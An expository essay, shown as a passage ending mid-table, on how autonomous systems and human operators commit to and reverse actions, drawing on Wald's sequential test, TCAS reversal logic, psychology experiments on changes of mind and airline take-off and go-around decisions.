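# When autonomous systems commit to an action and when human operators reconsider

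## What it means to commit to an action and to reassess it

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include robotaxis, some attack drones, many warehouse robots and the software agents that companies now build on language models. Human operators work alongside nearly all of them, supervising, taking over when something goes wrong, or doing the same job by hand. Anyone deciding how much to leave to the machine needs some idea of how machines and operators differ in making a decision and, at least as important, in abandoning one.

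A common view is that a program gathers information until it has enough and then acts, while a person may act on the same information but afterwards pauses, looks again and sometimes reverses the decision. Ramos (2026) summarizes this view in *We Shot the Wrong People* as "AI computes; it does not judge". A stronger version is that machines cannot hesitate at all.

That answer makes one claim about how programs decide, another about what they do afterwards, and a third, rather flattering one about people. *Commitment* is the point at which a person or program stops weighing whether to act and starts carrying out the action. *Reassessment* is weighing again, after commitment, whether the action should continue. In these terms, the common answer is that programs commit and people reassess. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what "enough information" means, and statisticians have had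 an exact account of that since the 1940s.

### Wald's sequential test

Older statistical tests fixed the number of observations in advance. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out what to do when observations arrive one at a time and each one costs something. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, gave the rule its classic form. For a sensor that watches for a threat, it runs as follows:

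1. Fix two explanations, "threat" and "no threat", and two tolerated error rates. Call α the chance of declaring a threat when there is none, and β the chance of missing one that is there.
2. Turn the error rates into two thresholds, (1−β)/α above and β/(1−α) below.
3. Take a reading. Divide its probability if there is a threat by its probability if there is none. This number is the likelihood ratio of the reading.
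4. Multiply it into a running total or, what comes to the same thing, add its logarithm to a running sum.
5. If the total has reached the upper threshold, act. If it has reached the lower one, stand down. Otherwise go back to step 3.

The upper threshold is the *decision threshold*: the amount of evidence at which a decision rule says "act".

The logarithms are there to make the arithmetic much easier. Turing (2015) used the same arithmetic to break ciphers in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a wartime paper that editors later typeset from the declassified manuscript. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds of a theory by a factor. A cipher problem can involve thousands of factors, so Turing added their logarithms instead of multiplying them. He measured evidence in "decibans", where one deciban raises the odds by about a quarter.

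Now put numbers in. Suppose the sensor gives a "threat" reading with probability 2/3 if there is a threat and 1/3 if there is not. A threat reading then has a likelihood ratio of 2 and doubles the odds. A contrary reading halves them. One of each cancels out, so only the net count matters. With a tolerated error of 1% each way, the upper threshold is 0.99/0.01, or 99. Six net threat readings bring the odds from an even start to 64 to 1, which falls short. Seven bring them to 128 to 1, and the rule acts. (In Turing's units each reading is worth about 3 decibans, and the threshold stands at 20.)

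Getting seven ahead takes about 21 readings on average, because a third of them point the wrong way even when the threat is real. A test that takes a fixed number of readings and goes by majority vote would need 47 to keep both error rates under 1%. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that Wald's test needs the fewest observations on average among all tests with the same power.

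The total reaches 128, past the threshold of 99, because the evidence arrives in discrete steps and the seventh step overshoots. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, point out that Wald derived his threshold formulas by assuming no overshoot. The formulas are therefore approximations, and in general they guarantee only that the two error rates add up to no more than the sum of the tolerated rates. Here the overshoot makes the true error rate lower than the tolerated one, at 1 in 129 each way.

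Assuming even starting odds matters more than the overshoot. If only one alarm in a hundred concerns a real threat, the odds start at 1 to 99, and seven net threat readings raise them to only 128 to 99, a probability of about 56%. The usual remedy, as in *Randomized Sensor Selection in Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2009), is to start the running sum from the logarithm of the prior odds instead of from zero. The sensor then needs fourteen net threat readings before the odds pass 99 to 1. A program that acts too soon may therefore be following the rule correctly from a bad starting value.

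### Reading on after the decision

Suppose the rule triggers an action after seven net threat readings, and the next seven readings all indicate no threat. The odds of a threat are back to even. A program that stopped taking readings when it acted still has the odds stored as 128 to 1, and the action goes ahead.

The common answer pictures a machine this way, and the picture fairly describes Wald's rule as he wrote it. But the rule stops at a decision because of the problem Wald was solving. A factory inspector who tests items from a batch pays for each test and has nothing further to decide once the batch has gone out. The optimality theorem likewise is about only the number of observations made before the decision. Someone with a different problem can keep updating the sum after the decision.

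Current software both commits and reassesses. *ConSol* (Lee, Qi and colleagues, 2025) asks a language model the same question repeatedly and uses Wald's test to stop once one answer clearly dominates, instead of asking dozens of times and taking the most frequent answer. On a set of competition mathematics problems, OpenAI's o3-mini model, at its medium setting, scored the same 90% with about 85% fewer tokens. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) applies the test to several models debating a question, and halts the debate when their measured agreement crosses a boundary or the rounds run out. Both designs stop collecting evidence once they reach a decision, which is reasonable because their purpose is to save computation. *E-valuator* (2025) is much closer to reassessment, because it runs a related test at every step while a software agent works on a task, to flag runs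 that are likely to fail.

A program that keeps reading also needs a rule for when to give up. The *reversal threshold* is the amount of contrary evidence at which an action already begun is abandoned. In the sensor example it is natural to express it as a net count. The program acts at seven, keeps counting, and abandons the action if the count falls to some lower number. Where to put that number is a real choice, because each option trades one kind of mistake against another:

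| The program abandons the action when the net count falls to | Chance of dropping a correct action at least once | Average further readings before dropping a mistaken one |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 3 |
| 4 | 12.5% | 9 |
| 0 (even odds) | 0.8% | 21 |
| −7 (the opposite threshold) | 0.006% | 42 |

In the top row, the two thresholds are so close together that a single contrary reading undoes the commitment and a single threat reading restores it. Half of all justified actions are interrupted, many of them more than once. Heaters can have the same problem. *Relay Control*, a page of teaching material on simple switching controllers, describes how noisy measurements make such a controller "chatter", switching the heater rapidly on and off. One remedy it gives is a dead zone, which means the heater switches only after the temperature has moved past its target by a set amount. In the sensor example,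 each further step of separation halves the number of false reversals but adds three readings to the average delay of a proper one, so no setting avoids both problems.

One example is TCAS (traffic alert and collision avoidance system), the collision-avoidance computer on airliners. It tells the pilots of one aircraft to climb and those of the other to descend, and it can reverse those instructions. *Safety analysis of upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (2009) explains that a reversal is typically a response to conditions that have deteriorated during the encounter. Rosenkrans (2009), in *Separation Anxiety*, noted that the logic then in use allowed only one switch between climbing and descending, so the system could not keep changing its instructions. Version 7.0 also would not reverse them if two aircraft converging in altitude stayed within 100 feet of each other. That can happen when one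 crew does not follow its instruction, so that both aircraft go up or down together. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), a briefing for pilots from the European air traffic organisation, lists this flaw as a contributory factor in two accidents, at Yaizu in Japan in 2001 and the mid-air collision at Überlingen in Germany in 2002.

This widely used machine could change its advice, so I would say it could reassess. The trouble lay in the conditions its designers had set for changing that advice.

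### The rule, the loop and the action

Most machines run a *control loop*, a repeated cycle of sensing, computing and acting, so they rarely decide only once. Many loops repeat dozens of times a second. People often call machine decisions "discrete", but this repetition makes the word ambiguous, since it can describe the rule, the loop or the action.

A rule is discrete if it turns a smoothly varying quantity into a yes or a no, as Wald's thresholds do. A loop is discrete if it runs in steps. At twenty cycles a second, the machine takes in no new information during the 50 milliseconds between steps. An action is discrete if it is all or nothing, like launching a missile, whereas brake pressure can vary continuously. These properties are independent. A lane-keeping controller may run in steps but have no threshold, making a small steering correction in every cycle. A person who pulls a trigger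 takes a discrete action without a clocked loop.

Nor is a threshold rule peculiar to machines. Psychologists describe quick human choices with a close relative of Wald's test, the diffusion model.

However fast its control loop runs, a system reassesses an action only if the loop checks whether the action should continue. Some controllers recompute the plan in every cycle, as in receding-horizon control, which plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first and then plans again. Others recompute only how to carry out a plan that an earlier step fixed. A braking controller can adjust the pressure on each wheel a hundred times a second, and so look extremely responsive, without any code that compares braking with not braking.

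### The point of no return

Even a program that reassesses an action in every cycle can get the result too late. The *point of no return* is the moment after which stopping is physically impossible or worse than continuing.

Suppose a car approaches a crossing at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and can brake at 7 m/s². Its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice its deceleration, 400/14, or about 29 metres. Stopping takes 20/7, or about 2.9 seconds. If the car is 40 metres from the crossing, it can travel about 11 metres before it must brake, which takes a little under 0.6 seconds. At twenty cycles a second, the system has eleven cycles in which to decide to stop, after which the car can no longer stop before the crossing.

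Braking is still useful when it is too late to stop in time. A car that starts to brake 20 metres before the crossing reaches it at about 11 m/s instead of 20, with less than a third of its original kinetic energy. The point of no return for stopping in time therefore comes before the point at which braking becomes useless, and it is useful to specify which one is meant. The "worse than going on" part of the definition covers cases such as a driver halfway past a lorry, who could fall back but would then spend longer in the oncoming lane.

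The braking is easy to undo. Suppose the car brakes on a false alarm, and the sensor from the earlier example gives one reading per cycle. On average it takes 21 further readings, about a second, for the odds to return to even. By then the car has slowed to about 13 m/s and can release the brakes, with little lost unless someone was close behind. An action this easy to reverse justifies a lower decision threshold, provided the program keeps checking the sensor. A missile launch requires the evidence beforehand, because there may be no way to act on evidence that arrives later.

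### Updating and model revision

All the calculations so far shift confidence between "threat" and "no threat". This is *updating*, which means changing one's confidence in explanations already under consideration. *Model revision* means adding an explanation or a goal that was not under consideration before, which updating cannot do.

If the sensor has jammed and reports "threat" every time, the two-explanation program has odds of 262,144 to 1 in favour of a threat after eighteen readings, and every further reading doubles them. A second program adds a third explanation, that the sensor has jammed, which starts out 1,000 times less likely than a real threat. A jammed sensor always reports a threat, while a working sensor facing a threat reports it only two times in three, so each threat reading favours the jam by a factor of 1.5. At the eighteenth reading in a row, the jam becomes more likely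 than a real threat. The two programs produce different results from the same data because only the second includes a jam among its explanations.

Turing ran into the same limit. In one example, three messages had the same pair of letters in the same position, and he calculated odds of about 60 to 1 that this was a general rule of the cipher. He then called the argument to some extent fallacious, because it allowed only two possibilities, a fixed rule or pure chance. The pair might have been fixed for that day only, or it might have stood for a common pair such as TH. He wrote that one must always bear in mind "the possibility of there being other theories not yet suggested". He also thought probability theory was most useful once the type of cipher was known and only the key remained to be found, and rather less useful for identifying the type.

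A designer can reduce the problem by adding explanations in advance, including a catch-all for "something else is going on". But somebody has to think of those explanations, and the catch-all gives little guidance on what to do next. With TCAS, people revised the logic outside the running program, over years. *Safety analysis of upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* describes how experience in service led them to re-examine reversal logic that had rested on assumptions and engineering judgment. This doesn't show that people can do the same in the middle of an emergency, as the common answer assumes.

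Four questions separate these possibilities in a given case:

1. **What was the commitment?** This means finding the moment at which weighing stopped, and the evidence and threshold behind it. A bad threshold or starting value is a fault in the original decision, and reassessment may have had nothing to do with it.
2. **What evidence came later?** If none came, neither a person nor a program had anything to reassess with.
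3. **Did the person or program use it?** Evidence can fail to reach the decision because nobody was reading, because the reversal threshold was too far off, or because it fitted none of the explanations under consideration.
4. **Was there still time to undo the action?** Evidence that arrives after the point of no return cannot tell a stubborn operator from a flexible one.

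## Laboratory experiments on people who change their minds

Since the 1960s, psychologists have tested on a small scale the common answer that people pause, look again and sometimes reverse a decision. They use choices so simple that the experimenter controls nearly all the evidence. People do reverse themselves in these experiments, and usually for the better. But the leading account of how they do it is Wald's test with a second threshold added, which a program can also run, so quick reversals are weak evidence that people have something programs lack.

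### The diffusion model

The *diffusion model* describes a quick choice between two options as a running total of noisy evidence. At each moment the total changes by a steady amount, the *drift*, plus a random amount. The drift is larger when the evidence is clearer. As in Wald's test, the person chooses when the total reaches an upper or a lower bound, one for each option. In their review *Metacognition in human decision-making*, Yeung and Summerfield (2012) point out that the model shares that test's efficiency. It also fits how people behave, including how they trade speed against accuracy.

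These experiments usually show a person a patch of moving dots. Some dots drift together to the left or right while the rest jump at random, and the person judges the direction of the drift. The experimenter sets the difficulty by changing the share of dots that move together.

*Changes of mind in decision-making* (Resulaj, Kiani and colleagues, 2009) gives the chance of a correct choice as 1/(1 + e^(−2μB)) and the average time to reach a bound as (B/μ) × tanh(μB), where μ is the drift and the bounds are at +B and −B. With the values fitted to one subject, and 12.8% of the dots moving together, the formulas give 73% correct choices after about 160 milliseconds of accumulation. Seeing the dots and starting to move take roughly another 320 milliseconds. Doubling the bound would raise accuracy to 88% but lengthen the accumulation to about 530 milliseconds. So a hasty person and a careful one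 may see the dots equally well and differ only in where they set the bound.

### Reversals after the dots disappear

The model described so far stops at the bound, like Wald's rule, so it does not allow for changes of mind. Resulaj and colleagues designed an experiment to detect them. Three people each held the handle of a robotic arm, with a mirror hiding their own arm. They watched the dots for up to two seconds and then moved the handle to a target 20 cm away, on the left or the right. The dots vanished as soon as the hand left its starting position.

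Most hand paths ran straight to a target, but on some trials the hand set off towards one target, swerved and finished at the other. To check that these swerves were not just clumsiness, the researchers also ran 400 trials in which all the dots moved the same way. Only two of those paths met their criterion for a reversal.

Resulaj and colleagues plotted the rate of reversals separately for each strength of motion and gave no overall share. Burk, Ingram and colleagues (2014), in *Motor Effort Alters Changes of Mind in Sensorimotor Decision Making*, used nearly the same task and saw reversals on 1–5% of trials in their easiest condition, which they noted was fewer than in 2009. As for whether the reversals helped, the 2009 paper reports that the majority corrected an error, and that all three people were more accurate at the end of the movement than at the start. (Yong (2009), in *Why people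 change their minds at the last second*, a news report on the experiment, has "almost all", which is too strong.)

This seems odd at first, because no new evidence appeared after the hand began to move. If the person already had the information to make a better choice, why didn't they use it the first time?

The nervous system's delays explain this. Recordings from monkeys suggest that evidence takes about 220 milliseconds to reach the brain areas that accumulate it, and that the movement starts about 80 milliseconds after the decision. For the three people in the experiment, the fitted delays totalled between 300 and 400 milliseconds. So when the hand starts to move, roughly the last third of a second of dots is still being processed and has not yet counted towards the choice.

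Resulaj and colleagues could check this because, at moments within each trial, the random dots drifted slightly more to the left or right than intended. Early fluctuations tended to favour the person's first choice. Fluctuations just before the movement normally had little effect on that choice, but on trials with a reversal they favoured the person's final choice. This counts against the alternative explanations that people were recalling earlier evidence or that the hand had moved the wrong way by mistake.

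The extended model works as follows:

1. Evidence accumulates until it reaches a bound, and the person commits to a choice.
2. The evidence in the pipeline keeps arriving and keeps changing the total.
3. If the total reaches a second bound, on the far side of neutral, the person reverses.
4. If a deadline passes first, the original choice stands.

The second bound is a reversal threshold. For the three subjects, it lay about 48%, 77% and 96% of the way from neutral to the opposite decision bound. In the sensor example from the previous section, the reversal threshold would fall between even odds and the opposite threshold, at the cautious end of the range. To change their minds, people needed more evidence than it took to make the other choice the likelier one. A version of the model in which they used all the evidence in the pipeline and chose the likelier side predicted too many reversals,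 and predicted them too late in the movement.

The model also explains why reversals tend to correct errors. After a wrong choice, the drift moves the total back towards the correct answer, while after a correct choice it usually moves the total further from the reversal threshold. Corrections were most common at intermediate difficulty, because contrary evidence rarely builds up fast enough when the motion is very weak, and there are few errors to correct when it is very strong. When two of the subjects followed an instruction to take more time, their first choices became more accurate and they reversed less often. A low rate of reversals can therefore reflect either stubbornness or a longer wait before choosing.

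It is less clear whether reversals have a separate bound. In *Changes of Mind in an Attractor Network of Decision-Making*, Albantakis and Deco (2011) reproduced the same pattern with a simulated network of 1,000 neurons, in which two groups of cells compete and the first choice and the reversal use the same threshold. The 2009 data support continued accumulation but do not show which mechanism produces it.

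The pipeline can't explain every reversal either. In *Changes-of-mind in the absence of new post-decision evidence*, Atiya, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2020) showed eleven people the dots for 800 milliseconds and asked them to respond only after the dots had gone. People still reversed on 3% of trials. When they had waited as asked, 72% of the reversals came more than 450 milliseconds after the dots disappeared, too late for evidence still in the pipeline to explain them. These reversals also followed slow first responses, whereas earlier work had linked reversals to fast ones. Atiya and colleagues propose that a separate group of neurons monitors uncertainty and, when it is high, excites both options again so that they compete once more. They tested this idea only in a simulation. If they are right, this process is closer than the pipeline explanation to what people usually mean by second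 thoughts, although a programmer could write the same rule into software.

### What makes people reluctant to reverse

People change their minds less often when doing so is more burdensome. When Burk and colleagues moved the two targets further apart, so that a change of mind meant a longer detour for the hand, three of their four subjects reversed less often, by as much as 90%. Their first choices hardly changed, so the extra distance seems to have affected only what happened after commitment. The researchers could not tell from the model whether people demanded more contrary evidence or just stopped considering it sooner. A force field that resisted the hand as it crossed between the targets made no significant difference, perhaps because it was too weak, so physical effort may not be exactly what discouraged reversals. Still, it is sensible to demand more evidence before a more burdensome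 reversal, and an engineer might well set a machine's threshold the same way.

The influence of early evidence is harder to justify. In Wald's test and the 2009 model, the total is at the bound at commitment however it got there, so earlier evidence should not affect a later reversal. Turner, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2022), in *An initial 'snapshot' of sensory information biases the likelihood and speed*, tested this with four people who judged which of two flickering grey squares was brighter. The squares stayed on screen for 1.5 seconds after the first response, and people could change their answer. When the first frame, lasting about 13 milliseconds, strongly favoured their first choice, they were less likely to reverse it and slower when they did. Turner and colleagues explain this by letting the first frame bias the drift, with an effect that fades. The first frame's influence should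 not be overstated, since evidence from 200 to 400 milliseconds after the squares appeared predicted reversals better than evidence from the first 200.

Confidence matters more for the comparison with machines. In *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias*, Rollwage, Loosen and colleagues (2020) showed people a sample of moving dots, asked them to choose the direction and rate their confidence, and then showed them a second sample before a final choice. Both samples always moved in the same direction, so anyone whose first choice was wrong then saw accurate evidence against it.

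In the first of three experiments, with 28 people, the researchers raised confidence without raising accuracy by having more dots move in both the correct and the incorrect direction. Confidence rose by only about 2.4 percentage points on average, but the increase varied a good deal between people, and those whose confidence rose more showed a larger drop in changes of mind (a correlation of −0.69).

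The second experiment, with 23 people, used response times to separate two reasons why a confident person might keep their first choice. The person may start the second round with a total already close to the original bound, which can be rational because strong earlier evidence ought to count. Or the drift itself may change, so that the same dots count for more when they agree with the first choice than when they disagree, which is a confirmation bias in a strict sense. Rollwage and colleagues found both effects, and the change in drift was larger.

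In the third experiment, the researchers recorded the brain activity of 25 people with magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. They trained a program to tell from these signals which way a person was leaning, then tracked its readout during the second sample. After high-confidence choices, confirming evidence moved the readout more than it did after low-confidence choices, while contrary evidence barely moved it (p = 0.008 for the combined effect). The readout is an indirect measure of the evidence the brain was accumulating, and the comparison here relied on people's own confidence ratings, but the result agrees with the response times from the second experiment.

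A program running Wald's rule has no such bias unless someone builds it in. In the sensor example, a contrary reading halves the odds however high they are. A confident program needs more contrary readings before it reverses because its odds have further to fall. The same was true of the confident people in these experiments, but they also gave each contrary reading less weight.

People's confidence can also change after they commit to a choice. In *A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence*, van den Berg, Anandalingam and colleagues had four people move a handle to one of four targets. Each target indicated both a direction and a level of confidence. The participants changed their confidence more often than their choice of direction. Some reassessment in the other experiments may therefore have gone undetected, because a person who becomes less sure but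 carries on makes the same movement as one who never wavers.

### Recordings from inside the brain

*Evidence accumulation in the pre-supplementary motor area and insula drives confidence* (Goueytes, Stockart and colleagues, 2025) gives a more direct view. The study included 21 epilepsy patients whose surgeons had placed electrodes inside their brains to prepare for an operation. They used a computer mouse to report their judgments about moving dots. They had up to six seconds and no pressure to hurry, and the dots stayed on screen while the patients moved the mouse, so they could keep gathering evidence after their first choice. They revised 9.64% of their choices.

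Activity that looked like accumulating evidence peaked before the decision in the pre-supplementary motor area, a region involved in preparing movements, but continued after the decision in the insula, a region folded deep inside the brain. In several regions, including these two, activity before a reversal resembled activity before a first choice. Goueytes and colleagues suggest that people change their minds by making a new decision in the same way they made the first. They urge caution because there were few reversals. They found nothing significant when they repeated the analysis using only the recording sites that had shown signs of accumulation.

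The share of revised choices varies widely from one experiment to another:

| Experiment | People | Evidence on screen after the first choice | Share of trials revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burk and colleagues | 4 | None | 1–5% with the targets close together |
| van den Berg and colleagues | 4 | None | 2.0–8.8%, including changes of confidence alone |
| Atiya and colleagues | 11 | Usually none | 3% |
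| Goueytes and colleagues | 21 | Dots remain | 9.64% |
| Turner and colleagues | 4 | Squares remain for 1.5 seconds | 23.91% |

People changed their minds most often in the experiments that left the evidence on screen, as one would expect if they keep using it after their first response. But these experiments also differed in other ways. Turner and colleagues, for example, made their task hard enough that a third of first responses were wrong, which left many errors to correct. Their subjects corrected an error on 18.53% of trials and changed a correct answer to a wrong one on 5.38%, so accuracy rose from about 67% to 80%. None of these figures is a general rate at which people change their minds.

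### Cancelling a movement

In the handle experiments, people had about half a second to change course while their hand was moving. Some actions do not allow this. Resulaj and colleagues give the example of a quick eye movement to a target, where a change of mind after the movement starts can lead only to regret or perhaps to learning.

Other experiments measure how late a person can cancel a movement before it starts. In the *stop-signal task*, people press a button as quickly as they can when a signal appears, but on some trials a second signal means they should not press. Logan and Cowan (1984), in *On the Ability to Inhibit Thought and Action*, described the result as a race between a process that produces the press and another that cancels it. Healthy young adults typically need a little over 200 milliseconds to cancel. If the press would have come 500 milliseconds after the first signal,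 a stop signal at 200 milliseconds leaves enough time to cancel it, but one at 400 does not.

Schultze-Kraft and colleagues (2016), in *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements*, tested how late people could cancel a movement they had chosen when to begin. They trained a computer to detect the readiness potential, an electrical signal that builds up in the brain over roughly the last second before such a movement. The computer showed a stop signal when it detected a readiness potential, and people earned points by pressing a button before the stop signal appeared. People could still cancel after the readiness potential had begun if the stop signal came more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement. If it came later, they could not keep the movement from starting.

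So people can prepare to move without being committed to moving, but they do reach a physical point of no return. A control loop running at twenty cycles a second would take four more readings in those 200 milliseconds. Whether the readings would help depends on the machine's own delays, such as the time its brakes and motors take to respond.

### From one second to several minutes

The limit on cancelling a movement should apply both to an operator who has deliberated for ten minutes and to someone who has watched dots for one second, because both have to press the button. It matters less for an operator with minutes to spare, because they can nearly always stop in time if they decide to, and the evidence their brain is still processing is a tiny part of the evidence they have.

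The effect of confidence is a better candidate for explaining failures that develop over minutes. Rollwage and colleagues expect motives and social pressure, such as the wish to appear consistent, to add to this effect in everyday decisions. But their samples of dots lasted 350 milliseconds, and the bias could weaken when people have time to notice that they are ignoring something. Yeung and Summerfield doubt that findings from simple, separate choices will apply to decisions that unfold over time as goals change.

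Resulaj and colleagues say their model does not cover changes of mind that depend on retrieving something from memory or adopting new values. Van den Berg and colleagues speculate that memory-based reassessment would turn evidence into confidence in much the same way.

Another limitation, which longer trials would not remove, is that in all these experiments the correct answer is one of the options people were given at the start. Albantakis, Branzi and colleagues (2012), in *A Multiple-Choice Task with Changes of Mind*, had 14 people choose between two directions and among four, and found no significant difference in how often they reversed. Choosing among four known options still calls for updating, whereas an operator may need model revision, such as realising that the instrument is broken or that the aircraft on the screen is not the one they think it is. An operator can also look for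 evidence by asking a colleague or checking a second display. The people watching the dots could do neither, so we can learn little from their reversals about the ability for which the common answer gives people the most credit.

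## Airline pilots: take-off decisions and landings that should be abandoned

Airline pilots, unlike the people watching dots, can look for more evidence, and they are trained in when to give up a plan as well as how to carry it out. Their decisions should therefore show whether trained people reliably reassess. Airlines require pilots to stop reconsidering late in the take-off run and fly, but to stay ready to abandon a landing late in the approach, even after the wheels have touched the runway.

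### Take-off and the speed V1

A pilot *rejects* a take-off by closing the throttles and braking while the aircraft is still on the runway. This works only up to a certain speed, called V1, because a faster aircraft needs more runway to stop and has less of it left. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, defines V1 in its guide to take-off safety as the highest speed at which a pilot can start to brake and still stop on the runway. The FAA also defines it as the lowest speed from which the aircraft can continue after an engine failure and be 35 feet up by the end of the runway.

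To set V1 for a given aircraft and runway, engineers compare two distances:

1. **Stopping:** the aircraft accelerates on all engines, loses one at least a second before V1, starts to brake at V1 and comes to rest.
2. **Continuing:** the aircraft loses the engine at the same moment, carries on with the others and climbs to 35 feet.

A higher V1 lengthens the stopping distance. It shortens the continuing distance, because all the engines have been pushing for longer. Crews typically get the V1 at which the two distances are equal, since it allows the heaviest take-off from that runway.

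Pilots often call V1 the decision speed. The FAA considers this name misleading because a pilot who only begins to decide at V1 will start braking after passing it. The calculation includes a margin of about two seconds, but the pilot needs that time to work the throttles and brakes.

A short delay in braking can send an aircraft off the end of the runway at high speed. Suppose V1 is 77 m/s (150 knots), the aircraft accelerates at 2 m/s² and brakes at 3 m/s², and the runway remaining at V1 is just enough to stop in: 77²/6, or about 990 metres. If the pilot brakes two seconds late, the aircraft has used 158 of those metres and is moving at 81 m/s. It leaves the end of the runway at about 40 m/s (77 knots).

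Most aircraft take off below the maximum weight for the runway and so have some runway to spare, but crews rarely have figures for how much. The FAA therefore advises them not to reject a take-off above V1, however much runway seems to remain, unless they have reason to think the aircraft is unsafe or unable to fly.

Well before V1, pilots already need a stronger reason to reject a take-off than they did at low speed. Training slides from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, list system failures, a burst tyre, and unusual noise or vibration among the reasons to reject at low speed. At high speed, the only reasons listed are an engine failure, a fire, or an aircraft that is unsafe or unable to fly. Airlines usually switch to the high-speed list at 80 or 100 knots, according to *Rejecting a Takeoff After V1…Why Does It (Still) Happen?* (van Es, 2010), a study for the Dutch aerospace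 laboratory NLR. In the terms used here, the reversal threshold rises with speed and becomes very high at V1.

Designers also give pilots fewer reasons to reconsider a take-off. Van Es notes that most modern aircraft suppress various system warnings from about 80 knots until 1,500 feet after take-off, so that a minor fault does not prompt a dangerous stop.

### What happens when pilots stop late

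By the end of 2003, western-built jets had made about 430 million take-offs. The FAA estimates that pilots rejected one in 3,000. It counts 97 rejections that ended in serious overruns, of which 57 were accidents that killed more than 400 people in total. About 2% of rejections began above 120 knots. If all 97 overruns came from that 2%, roughly one in thirty high-speed rejections ended in a serious overrun.

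In 55% of the overruns, the pilot began to stop above V1. The FAA judged that in about 52% the aircraft could have continued the take-off and landed safely, though it acknowledges that nobody can be certain afterwards. More than three-quarters of the aircraft still had full power.

In one of these accidents, the crew noticed a vibration at 120 knots. It grew stronger, and the captain took over the controls and rejected the take-off four to eight seconds after the vibration began, when the aircraft had just passed V1. The aircraft reached 158 knots, ran off the end of the runway at 35 knots and stopped with its nose in a swamp, wrecked. Investigators found that two tyres had failed.

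The captain did reassess, but took too long. The FAA gives 3 to 6 knots per second as typical acceleration near V1, so a delay of four to eight seconds adds between 12 and 48 knots. Waiting to see whether the vibration gets worse is sensible when each further observation does little harm, as in Wald's test. On a runway, each second of waiting does more harm than the last, with a sharp increase at V1. An immediate stop at 120 knots would probably have kept the aircraft on the runway, although under the high-speed list vibration alone was not a reason to stop.

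Van Es studied 135 accidents and serious incidents between 1980 and 2008 in which pilots began to stop above V1. In 90% of them the aircraft did not stop on the runway. The sample leaves out late rejections that ended harmlessly, so this figure is not the risk of late rejections in general. He wanted to know whether a training package that the industry released in 1993 had helped. The rate of such events fell by about 25% afterwards, but better engines, better tyres or the suppressed warnings could also explain the drop. The share of rejections that he judged mistaken fell only from 51% to 44%.

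He thinks the difficulty is recognising when an aircraft is unsafe to fly. For an engine failure, pilots can read the engine instruments and compare their speed with V1. No instrument shows that an aircraft is unsafe to fly, and about four in five of the late rejections had causes other than the engines. At Frankfurt in 1993, the captain of a Boeing 747 saw two buzzards over the runway, then heard a loud bang and felt the aircraft swing left. He concluded that birds had damaged two engines and rejected the take-off at 177 knots, above V1, but the bang had come from a buzzard in one engine.

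Pilots are sometimes right to reject a take-off above V1, so a complete ban would prevent such misjudgments but also forbid some correct decisions. The FAA gives the example of a flock of birds that knocks out both engines of a twin-engined aircraft, and OPSGROUP's *Rejected take-offs aren't new* cites a real case, the 2017 accident to an MD-83 airliner. Under the rule to continue above V1, pilots don't have to reconsider after familiar failures, but in exceptional cases they must do something close to model revision in a second or two. SKYbrary's *Rejected Takeoff* reports that Airbus has settled one case in advance, advising pilots to continue after a single tyre failure from 20 knots below V1 if nothing else seems damaged.

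### The stabilised-approach rule

Crews have more time to decide during landing than during take-off, and they can change their minds for much longer. An approach is *stabilised* when the aircraft is on the right path at the right speed, is ready to land and needs only small corrections. If the approach is not stabilised by a set height, or becomes unstable below it, the crew must *go around*, which means adding power and climbing away, then trying again or flying elsewhere.

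Most airline rules resemble the guidance that the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit safety organisation, issued in 2000. It sets the height at 1,000 feet above the ground when pilots are flying on instruments in cloud or poor visibility, and at 500 feet in clear conditions. Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, the final report of the Foundation's research on the subject, propose these criteria:

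- **Path:** only small changes of heading and pitch are needed, and on an instrument landing the aircraft is within one division of the guidance display.
- **Configuration:** the wheels are down and the flaps are set for landing.
- **Speed and descent:** the aircraft is between its reference landing speed and 10 knots above it, with steady thrust, and is descending at no more than 1,000 feet per minute.

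A crew descending at a normal 700 feet per minute has about 86 seconds before touchdown at 1,000 feet and about 43 seconds at 500 feet. Even after touchdown, the pilots can abandon the landing until they deploy the thrust reversers, so they usually get evidence against landing while they can still act on it.

### How often crews continue

Crews rarely go around when an approach is unstable. Blajev and Curtis put unstable approaches at 3.5–4% of all approaches, and report that crews carry on and land in 95–97% of these cases. The often-quoted 97% is the upper end of that range and comes from conference presentations in 2011 and 2013. Organisations that track compliance told the project, off the record, that crews went around in about 3–5% of cases, which is consistent with that range. A couple of airlines, however, claimed that their crews went around in nearly 100% of cases.

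The figure also depends on what counts as unstable. Most airline rules require a go-around if the approach fails to meet even one criterion, while a US government data programme counts an approach as unstable only when it fails to meet more than two.

Blajev and Curtis say that going around could prevent 54% of all accidents. They get this figure by multiplying the 65% of accidents that happen during approach and landing by 83%. In their summary, however, 83% is the share of runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the end or side of the runway, that a go-around could have prevented. Excursions make up 33% of accidents, which would reduce the result to about 27%. Elsewhere they cite an analysis that gives "more than 80 percent" for all approach and landing accidents, which would support the 54% figure. The decision to go around would be important at either figure.

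### Why pilots continue

*Plan continuation* is the tendency to carry on with a plan when conditions no longer suit it. Pilots call it "press-on-itis". An earlier Foundation task force identified it in 42% of 76 approach and landing accidents and serious incidents.

To find out why it happens, the project surveyed 2,340 pilots online. Each described a recent unstable approach. Those who had both continued and gone around within five years received one of the two events to recall at random, so that a difference between cautious and bold pilots would not explain the answers. The main results for these pilots were:

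| What pilots reported | Recalled going around | Recalled continuing |
|---|---|---|
| The instability was risky or unmanageable (1–6) | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| Confidence in their ability to go around (1–6) | 5.29 | 5.34* |
| Agreement with the company's rules (1–6) | 4.29 | 4.24* |
| Influence of pressure from peers or the profession (1–4) | 1.55 | 1.81 |
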